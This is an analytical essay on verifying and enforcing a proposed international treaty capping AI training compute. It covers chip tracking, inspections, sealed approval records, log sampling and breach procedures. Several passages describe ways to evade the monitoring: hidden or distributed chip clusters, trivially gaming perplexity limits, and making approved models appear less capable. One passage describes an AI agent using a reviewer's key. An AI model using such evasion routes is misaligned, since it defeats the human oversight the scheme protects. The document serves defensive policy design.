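Verification is how parties find out whether others are keeping a treaty. The example treaty's training cap and approval duty need very different kinds of verification. Inspectors can do much of the checking for the training cap by examining chips and electricity use, without trusting the developer, but most of their evidence on approvals will come from the developer.

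### Declaring and finding the chips

The most detailed plan for checking a training cap is the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It starts with hardware because AI chips are expensive, specialised and made in very few factories. A technical body would run the inspections under an executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China.

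The draft applies to any cluster of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a job together, or have links faster than 25 gigabits a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party must bring all such clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their chips, with locations and serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before it moves any chips. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so that a government can't write off working chips as scrap and install them somewhere else.

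Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Production would stop at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain, which would need separate monitoring.

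Chips that owners have already installed are harder to track. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find from its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments could search their own territory using sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. But this helps only if the government wants to find the chips, which it would not if the secret project were its own.

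### Watching the chips at work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. Under the MIRI draft, anyone may carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without telling the inspectors. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the party must first hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, after checking that it uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are forbidden, with a few possible exceptions for uses such as medicine.

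A lower cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Without it, developers could keep improving the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

The inspectors could be overloaded, like the employee with 5,000 requests. A site with 100,000 chips could in principle complete more than 300 runs a day at 10^22 FLOP each, and two governments would have to sign off on every run. The draft would let the technical body presume approval for safe categories of work. That would reduce the load, but it would also give developers a reason to describe a general model as a medical one.

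Inspectors also need to know that nobody is training a model without declaring it. The draft suggests cameras, resident inspectors and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors can also repeat part of the declared work. The operator saves the state of the model every hour, along with the code and data. Inspectors pick an hour, rerun the computation from that saved state on chips they trust, and check whether the result matches the next one. Slow cables can also leave a data centre able to serve users but unable to train anything large, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. If inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

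The declared work has to account for almost all of a site's computing. If it accounts for 95 per cent of what 100,000 chips did, the remaining 5 per cent is equivalent to the work of 5,000 chips. At 50 per cent efficiency, 5,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in under five days.

Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to check whether somebody is training a model than whether an existing model is doing forbidden research. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this difficulty to matter much. It matters more now that AI writes most of the production code at a company like Google DeepMind. Inspectors may have to monitor what models are used for as well as how they are trained.

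### How small a cluster matters

Sixteen H100s, each with a peak of 989 teraFLOP (989 × 10^12 operations) a second, do about 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second at 50 per cent efficiency. They would need about 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, and four years to reach the cap of 10^24. These chips do coarser 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so using it would halve both times. The draft sets the line at 16 chips because a cluster too small to declare can reach the monitoring level but would take years to break the cap.

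This margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 0.6 of a chip can do in three years what 16 chips can do now. The last column of the table shows how long each cluster would need, three years from now, to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today.

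| Hidden cluster | Chance of finding it, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time for the same ability in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Easy | 5.6 hours | 12 minutes |
| 10,000 | Probably possible | 2.3 days | 2 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 23 days | 21 hours |
| 100 | Quite difficult | 234 days | 9 days |
| 16 | Very difficult | 4 years | 54 days |

After a little over four years, more efficient training could let a developer match what takes 10^24 FLOP today with less than 10^22 FLOP, and do so without any monitoring. The MIRI draft therefore bans research that would make training more efficient. It also bans research on spreading a training run over many small sites, because a government that hid 16 chips in each of a hundred basements, and got them to work together, could reach the cap in 15 days.

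The figures also depend on how much computation a dangerous model needs, which may be less than many people assumed. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said AI may speed up this progress as it takes on more of the research. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could do 10^26 FLOP in 234 days.

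backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring computation. A reply pointed out that McCandlish had said "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may have needed more. A rival would also have to know Anthropic's methods to get the same result from the same computation. Still, the disclosure weakens any plan that assumes only enormous data centres are dangerous. It does less damage to a cap of 10^24, which is a hundred times lower, than to the threshold of 10^26 that California uses in its AI law. Anthropic has itself recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 since June.

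### What nuclear and chemical inspectors can do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. States declare their material, inspectors measure it, and any difference needs an explanation. The agency bases its timetable on how long a state would need to turn the material into a bomb. For separated plutonium, its goal is to detect the loss of eight kilograms within about a month.

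By the same logic, inspectors of AI clusters would have to be on site almost constantly. In the 90 days between two updates of the chip register, 100,000 H100s could do almost 400 times the computation that the cap allows. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, but 100,000 H100s would pass the cap in less than six hours.

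The IAEA's worst failure was missing undeclared nuclear material in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that the country had run a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site where they had regularly visited other buildings. States then agreed on a stronger template for inspection agreements, which gives the agency wider access and lets it collect dust samples. Work with enriched uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later. An AI training run leaves no such residue, only electricity bills, company records and the model itself, which fits on a few disks.

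New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, offers a better model for two rivals. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year without accusing the other of anything. At a missile base, the hosts said how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and never resumed them.

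The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows a party that suspects another of breaking it to demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. No party is known to have demanded one. When Britain accused Russia of the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, it asked the convention's inspectors to analyse samples in England rather than search laboratories in Russia. A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal how it got its information, will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect a similar demand in return.

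The MIRI draft includes challenge inspections but may make them even harder to use. Its executive council approves them, and the council's "proactive" decisions require consensus. If an approval counts as proactive, the United States or China could block any inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, would suit an AI treaty better. With only two council members, the simplest version of that rule would give neither a veto.

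A drafter could also borrow the idea of an inspection quota from New START and allow each side, say, 20 short-notice visits a year to sites of its choice, including undeclared ones. If inspections are routine, a visit does not imply an accusation. But each side would need good intelligence to choose the sites. If one of 400 possible buildings housed a hidden cluster, 20 random visits would have a 5 per cent chance of finding it.

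### Informants and researchers

People who work on a secret project may reveal it. The MIRI draft protects and rewards whistleblowers and gives them a confidential channel to the technical body. If each of 200 staff independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting in a given year, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will report that year. But people in a dictatorship do not decide independently, since they all fear the same police. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of people and stayed secret for more than fourteen years after the convention took effect. AI agents could make secrets easier to keep by doing most of the work. If only 20 people knew about the project, the same calculation would give 18 per cent.

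The draft's ban on research would also require inspectors to track researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. American and Chinese officials would interview them, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The researcher's own government could sit in on interviews to prevent misconduct, which would also let it hear what its citizens told foreigners. *Article IX*, another version of the same provision, would assign these tasks to an international agency and let it track researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their employment.

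Monitoring research is the most intrusive part of the plan and probably the weakest. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily detect an idea that a researcher writes in a notebook at home. Many democracies would also find it hard to justify tracking people who have broken no law. Monitoring could still slow algorithmic progress, because most researchers want to publish and keep their jobs, but drafters shouldn't count on it to stop a government's own project.

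### Tools in use and tools on paper

No treaty yet applies any of these methods to AI chips. Some would need only an agreement, while others need years of engineering.

| Tool | State in 2026 | What inspectors would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power records, sales records | In use | Where large sites are and who bought chips |
| Cameras, seals, resident inspectors | Routine in the nuclear industry | Whether anybody has moved or rewired declared chips |
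| Location checks based on signal delay | Nvidia announced optional software in late 2025 | Roughly where a chip is, if its owner cooperates |
| Slow links between chips | Ordinary hardware, untried in a treaty | That the chips can't train a large model together |
| Repeating declared work | Described in research, not used by any treaty inspectors | Whether the declared job really ran |
| Tamper-resistant meters and switches inside chips | Proposed | How much each chip computed, and on what |

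In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that chip meters able to withstand a skilled government that feared being caught were still two to five years away. An earlier study had given the same range a year before, and they had seen little progress since. Until such meters exist, a treaty would have to rely on people on site.

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, described in 2023 how the parts of a verification system could work together. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep enough records to show which training run had produced that model. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips and ask for the records behind each fingerprint. The scheme still depends on knowing where the chips are, because inspectors can only sample chips they know about.

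### Computation or perplexity

Computation is only a stand-in for the capabilities people fear. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit those capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

Suppose a model gives the second-to-last word of a sentence a probability of 1/2 and the last word 1/8. Its perplexity on these two words is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities, 2 and 8, which is 4. It would have the same perplexity if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

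*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki, the chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and to cross them only when they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. It also reports that GPT-3.5 scored roughly 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These scores must be losses rather than perplexities, because perplexity can't be lower than 1.

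OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, an idea that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed on 30 November. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal leaves out most of what a treaty drafter would need. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

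Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concerns that a cap would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

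Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov doubts we can assume, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The cap would achieve less if developers responded by putting more effort into the later stages of development, as they might.

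A perplexity limit would be fairly simple to cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives every word containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity is infinite, so it meets any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones, so auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would save up better algorithms while the limit held, then advance very quickly once it was relaxed. They still support the proposal as a standard that others could improve.

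A treaty could use computation for the limit and perplexity to decide when to change it. Inspectors can estimate a run's computation before it starts and compare the estimate with the chips and electricity used. Computation also covers reinforcement learning, which the MIRI draft counts as training. Perplexity reflects better algorithms, which a count of operations doesn't capture. Inspectors would keep a secret collection of text and test each approved model on it. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP in 2028 predicted the text as well as one trained with 10^24 in 2026, algorithms would have improved about tenfold, and the parties would have a reason to lower the cap to 10^23. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could make this kind of urgent change immediately, but it would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council agreed.

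Developers would then have a motive to make their approved models seem less capable than they are. Inspectors would have to check for this with other tests, such as programming or mathematics tests.

### Sealing the record of a human decision

None of these measurements shows whether a human approved a run. People who study weapons have worked longest on a similar problem. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for a group of scientists who campaign against autonomous weapons. They point out that a remotely controlled drone may need only a software change to attack by itself, and they consider it virtually impossible to prove that no such software exists. Their scheme instead lets a state show afterwards that a human ordered a particular attack.

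The scheme relies on a hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters even one bit of the file, the code no longer matches, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. An attack would go through these steps:

1. The operator and the commander unlock the console with personal keys, which identify them.
2. The console records the data on the screen, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands and view.
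3. When the operator orders an attack, a sealed device computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call this a "glass box", because all parties know its design.
4. The state keeps the record. Inspectors collect only the hashes.
5. A second glass box on the weapon receives the hash and notes when the weapon fires.
6. If someone later questions the attack, the state produces the record, and inspectors check it against the hash.

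If the records show that the weapon fired before the operator gave the order, the order cannot have caused the attack. Until there is a dispute, inspectors hold only meaningless strings of characters, so anyone who stole them would learn nothing about the state's tactics. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expect such records, together with routine inspections and ordinary intelligence work, to deter states from cheating.

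The same design would work for the approval duty. One box would sit at the reviewers' desks and seal the request, the material they saw and their decision. Another would sit in the data centre's system for assigning work to chips and record when each run starts and which approval it carries. An inspector could then detect an approval written after the run began. Reviewers make decisions more slowly than an operator does, and their records would contain less video, so they would cost less to store.

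Some parts of the scheme are out of date. A hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the box sealed it, but the record may have been false from the start. Faking a video of an operator at a console was hard in 2013 and is now easy, so the camera would have to sign its pictures, and inspectors would have to check the camera. An AI agent could also use a reviewer's key if the key were a password, so the key should be a physical object that works only with the reviewer present. Even then, it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person, as Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge.

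### Sampling the log

Inspectors cannot read every record, but they can check a random sample. Suppose 1 per cent of the logged runs lack a proper approval. The chance that 300 randomly chosen runs all have one is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so inspectors who check 300 runs have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one without proper approval. If only one run in a thousand lacks it, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

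Random sampling is good at detecting frequent violations, such as a laboratory often skipping reviews on Friday evenings, but it will probably miss a single important breach. If one training run out of 10,000 lacked approval, a random sample of 300 would have only a 3 per cent chance of including it. Inspectors should therefore check all the largest runs and every change to a training objective, and sample the rest.

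Sampling a log won't reveal bad cases that the developer left out of it. A laboratory could log 10,000 approved runs and do another 100 in secret, and an inspector who read all 10,000 records would find nothing wrong. Inspectors therefore need an independent estimate of the site's total computation to compare with the log. A site with 100,000 H100s at 50 per cent efficiency does about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP a day. If inspectors can estimate this from its power use to within 5 per cent, they could be off by up to about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to hide 21 runs of 10^22 FLOP every day. Inspectors can use power meters to detect a large breach of the cap after a few days, but not to confirm that people approved every run the approval duty covers.

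Since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has rejected new website security certificates that don't appear in public logs, so an issuer gains nothing by leaving one out. AI chips could similarly block any job above 10^22 FLOP that lacked a logged approval, but the tamper-resistant hardware this requires doesn't exist yet. Until then, inspectors could check finished models. Any model that a company sells or a government uses would need a complete log of its training, and the lack of one would be evidence of a breach. Inspectors would still miss models that their owners kept hidden.

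### Approval and judgement

A good record can prove that someone with a particular key approved a particular request at a particular time, and show what was on the screen, but it can't prove that the person read the material, understood it or felt free to refuse. Beyond approval, Gubrud and Altmann would require a commander to have enough information to decide "without relying on machine assessment", and to hold fire otherwise. A console record can at least show whether the raw information was available. Reviewers of a training run could hardly meet the same standard, because nobody can review trillions of words of training data without a machine's help.

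Inspectors can look for indirect signs that reviewers judged the requests they handled. If reviewers spent an average of eleven seconds on each request, they almost certainly did not judge them. A longer average, such as eleven minutes, doesn't prove that they did, because they may have left requests open while doing something else. The planted requests described earlier are a stronger test, especially if inspectors write them. Inspectors could also pick twenty decisions and ask the reviewers, separately and without their managers, what each request was for and what would have made them refuse it. A reviewer who had thought about a request last week should be able to answer.

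These methods measure how a team usually performs, but they cannot show that anyone exercised judgement on the run that turns out to matter. A treaty that promised to verify "meaningful" approval would therefore lead to disputes that no inspector could settle. It is better to require the parts that inspectors can check, such as separate reviews, access to the code, a daily limit and a minimum catch rate, and to accept that these are only a substitute for judgement.

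### Secrecy against assurance

Every check reveals something, and rivals will want to see as much and show as little as they can. Under the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors would examine the code and data for American training runs, and American inspectors would do the same in China. They would not be allowed to take storage devices out of the building, but a good algorithmic idea can fit in one sentence, and an inspector who understands it will remember it. New START's inspectors needed only the number of warheads, so they could count them with the covers on, but somebody checking that a training run uses no forbidden technique has to look at the techniques it does use.

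Companies sometimes disclose secrets when they see a good reason to. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's scores would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He considered shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic published its curve twelve days later, and McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing its training computation also put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Both companies are in the same country and voluntarily disclosed only a few numbers, which is a much smaller step than opening source code to a foreign government.

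A drafter can limit what inspections reveal by giving inspectors more access only when they have more reason to ask for it. In the example treaty, inspectors might routinely receive hashes, chip counts and the total computation at each site. If the totals didn't match the log, they could read the entries for the days in question. They would see code only for runs above 10^22 FLOP or during a challenge inspection, and then only on the host's computers, with the host's staff in the room. Software that both sides had examined could check some of this material and report only whether it had found a forbidden technique. Each side would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in that software, so each would want to build its own copy from the agreed code.

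Military data centres are the hardest to check. The MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, since armies and intelligence agencies would otherwise reject the treaty. But a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it at such a site. One compromise is to let a party keep a few secret sites, but limit the number of chips at each and let inspectors count every chip going in or out. With a limit of 1,000 H100s, a secret site would need 23 days to reach the training cap and more than six years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Those times would shorten as algorithms improved, so the parties would have to lower the limit along with the cap.

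## Answering a breach

Suppose inspectors report that a data centre used 8 per cent more electricity last month than its log of training runs accounts for. The cause could be a faulty meter, a record-keeping error or a secret project. Drafters have to settle in advance who investigates the cause, who decides on a response, and how a state that broke the treaty can return to good standing.

### From suspicion to response

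Treaties with a procedure for this usually go through five steps, and an accused state with a veto can stop most of them.

1. **Consultation.** The worried state asks for an explanation. Nobody decides anything yet, but the accused state can stall unless it has a deadline.
2. **A finding of fact.** Inspectors, a panel or a council establish what happened. If the accused state can block the finding, its accusers have only their own intelligence, which other countries may not believe.
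3. **A decision.** A political body, or each party for itself, decides whether the facts amount to a breach and which response to allow. A veto here leaves a proven breach unanswered.
4. **A measure.** The parties normally carry it out themselves, so a state that disagrees can quietly stay out of it.
5. **A way back.** Somebody certifies that the state has put things right. At this step the accusers' veto is the problem, because a state that can never satisfy them has no reason to try.

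Drafters can weaken a veto by reversing the usual consensus rule, under which disagreement blocks a measure. The measure then goes ahead unless enough states vote to stop it, as with challenge inspections for chemical weapons.

The second step needs more care than an angry government will want to take. Suppose 100 sites look suspicious and two of them hide a forbidden run. If the evidence correctly implicates 90 per cent of the guilty sites and wrongly implicates 5 per cent of the innocent ones, it will on average implicate 1.8 guilty sites and 4.9 innocent ones, so an accused site would have only a 27 per cent chance of being guilty.

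### What the law allows if the treaty is silent

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for responding to a material breach, which it defines as an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". A secret training run far above the cap would qualify, but a report filed one day late almost certainly would not.

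Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. If there are more parties, the others may do so by unanimous agreement, either towards the violator alone or for everyone. A state that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party except the violator may suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position, and lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example. The Convention requires three months' notice except in cases of special urgency. An AI treaty should set a much shorter notice period, since a large cluster can exceed the training cap within hours.

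An injured state may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to make the violator comply. Under the International Law Commission's articles of 2001, the injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, must not involve force, and must end when the violator complies. They don't require a material breach and can concern a different subject from the breach, such as landing rights for airlines.

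Suspending a training cap is an awkward response to a breach, because one party's oversized run would then free all the others to conduct their own. A government that joined because it feared such runs would be adding to the danger. The United States responded better in 2023, after Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty. It withheld data and missile notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, but both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads. Parties to an AI treaty could similarly stop sharing chip registers with a violator while keeping the cap, though each side would then know less about the other.

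### Iran and the Security Council

In the nuclear regime, the 35 states on the IAEA's board can decide by vote that a state has broken its inspection agreement, and report the breach to the UN Security Council. The accused state has no veto on the board. The Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, including sanctions against itself.

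Referring breaches to the UN Security Council worked for a while with Iran. After the IAEA's board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some nuclear activities and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, which a 2015 deal suspended. Because Russia or China might later refuse to restore the sanctions, the negotiators made their return the default. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. France, Germany and Britain used this "snapback" in 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

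On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger opposed. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls Council action unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. Eight days later the two countries vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who were supposed to monitor the restored sanctions. Eleven of the Council's 15 members had supported it, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal* (2026). Russia argues that the Council's role in the matter ended when the resolution behind the 2015 deal expired in October 2025, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions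 panel in contentious session*. The reversed rule legally restored the sanctions, but it couldn't make Russia and China apply them or ensure that experts monitored them.

Israel and the United States used force against Iran without the Council's authorization. The board found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). American strikes followed. Iran then suspended cooperation and still refuses inspectors access to the bombed sites, saying safe access is impossible. As a result, nobody outside Iran can verify what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The board's vote probably didn't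 cause the attack, which must have taken months to prepare, but other governments may still conclude that a formal finding is dangerous to them even if the Council does nothing.

### Syria's voting rights

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can penalise a fellow member without the Security Council. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks, so the convention's members voted the next year to set up their own investigation team. In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine.

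The executive council of the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the convention, gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, declare any other chemical weapons it still had, and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the full membership took away its rights to vote, stand for the council and hold office, but left all its duties in place (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021). Syria was the first member to lose its rights since the organisation began in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021).

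DW reports that 87 states voted for suspension, 15 voted against and 34 abstained, and that the decision needed two thirds. The motion passed only because abstentions were not counted. Its supporters had 85 per cent of the votes cast but only 64 per cent of the states taking part. When many members abstain, "two thirds of those present and voting" is a much easier test to meet than "two thirds of those present".

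The penalty came four years after the attacks and was mild. President Assad's government never met the conditions for getting its rights back. Syria's policy changed because that government fell in December 2024. The new authorities opened sites, handed over documents and declared facilities that Assad had hidden. But the 2021 decision required Syria to complete every measure before regaining its rights, and 19 of the 26 issues the inspectors had raised were still unresolved in late June 2026, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

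Members therefore changed the condition. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the executive council restore the rights in view of "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. The council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the organisation cited a change in circumstances. Keeping the original condition would have punished a cooperative government for its predecessor's secrets. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by returning rights in stages. For example, a state could regain its vote once inspectors have full access, and its eligibility for office once they have resolved every issue.

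### Trade retaliation and the missing judges

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel decides whether a member has broken the rules. If the loser doesn't comply, arbitrators work out how much trade the breach costs the winner. The winner may then raise tariffs or withhold other benefits by an equivalent amount. Before 1995 the loser could block the panel's report. Since then the report has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

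Brazil used this system against American cotton subsidies. It complained in 2002, won on appeal in 2005 and got permission to retaliate in 2009. In March 2010 it published a list of American goods that would face higher tariffs and threatened to suspend some patent and copyright protection. Within weeks the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and it settled the case in 2014 with a final $300 million. The United States kept subsidising its own growers in the meantime, so Brazil mostly got money rather than compliance.

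Smaller states have less to threaten with. After the United States shut out Antigua's online casinos, Antigua won the right in 2007 to withhold $21 million a year in intellectual property protection. More than a decade later, it was still asking the United States for a settlement.

WTO retaliation also normally covers only harm done after the violator's deadline to comply, so the violator gains from delay. Brazil waited seven years for permission to retaliate, about twelve times as long as the estimated American lead over China in AI.

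The United States then disabled the system by blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, whose judges it accused of exceeding their powers. The body needs three judges to hear an appeal, and by December 2019 too few remained. A state that loses can now appeal to a court with no judges, which keeps the panel's report from taking effect and the winner from getting permission to retaliate. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a nickel ore case to the European Union. The EU, China and others have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead, but the United States has not joined them. To prevent such a blockage in an AI treaty, drafters could let judges stay in office until their successors arrive, or have a neutral official fill any post that is empty for 60 days.

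### The dispute process in the MIRI draft

Article XI of the MIRI draft sets much shorter deadlines than these systems. A party that suspects another of a breach notifies that party, the treaty's technical body and the Executive Council. The accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and think even five may be too long. In five days, 100,000 H100s at 50 per cent efficiency could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train GPT-4.

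If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the Executive Council, which may ask the technical body for evidence and hold closed sessions. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

Article XII defines those actions, which include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take them against any state, including a non-party, if there is credible evidence that the state is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement or is about to. The party should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex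 territory or try to change the other state's government.

| System | Who establishes the facts | Who decides on the response | Can one state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspections | Inspectors and the IAEA board | Security Council | Yes, any permanent member |
| Chemical weapons | Inspectors and investigators | Members, by two thirds of votes cast | No |
| Trade | A panel of experts | Arbitrators set the amount and the winner retaliates | Yes, by appealing to a body with no judges |
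| MIRI draft, Article XI | Technical body and Executive Council | Executive Council | Probably, if it sits on the Council |
| MIRI draft, Article XII | The acting party | The acting party | No |

### If the violator is the United States or China

Suppose China suspects a secret training run at an American military data centre. Washington denies it within the five days. China asks for a challenge inspection, but Article X lets the United States block it. China then asks the Council to find a violation, and Washington would certainly argue that this is a "proactive" decision, which also needs its consent. The technical body can order a lab to pause a run, but any Council member can veto the order.

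China could still restrict trade by itself, or appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has another veto. It could also take protective action under Article XII without anyone's permission. The Executive Council would review that action afterwards, but by the same reading of the consensus rule, China could block any finding against itself. The draft would therefore let a superpower stop an inspection of its own territory but leave its rival free to decide on an attack. The result is the same if China is the violator. The process should work much better against a third country, since Washington and Beijing could then act together.

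Scher and colleagues chose a small council because the two countries dominate AI and a small body can react quickly. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is another version of the draft, published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. It has a council of 15 that decides most matters by majority. The accused state would have only one of the 15 votes, but a superpower may refuse to join on those terms.

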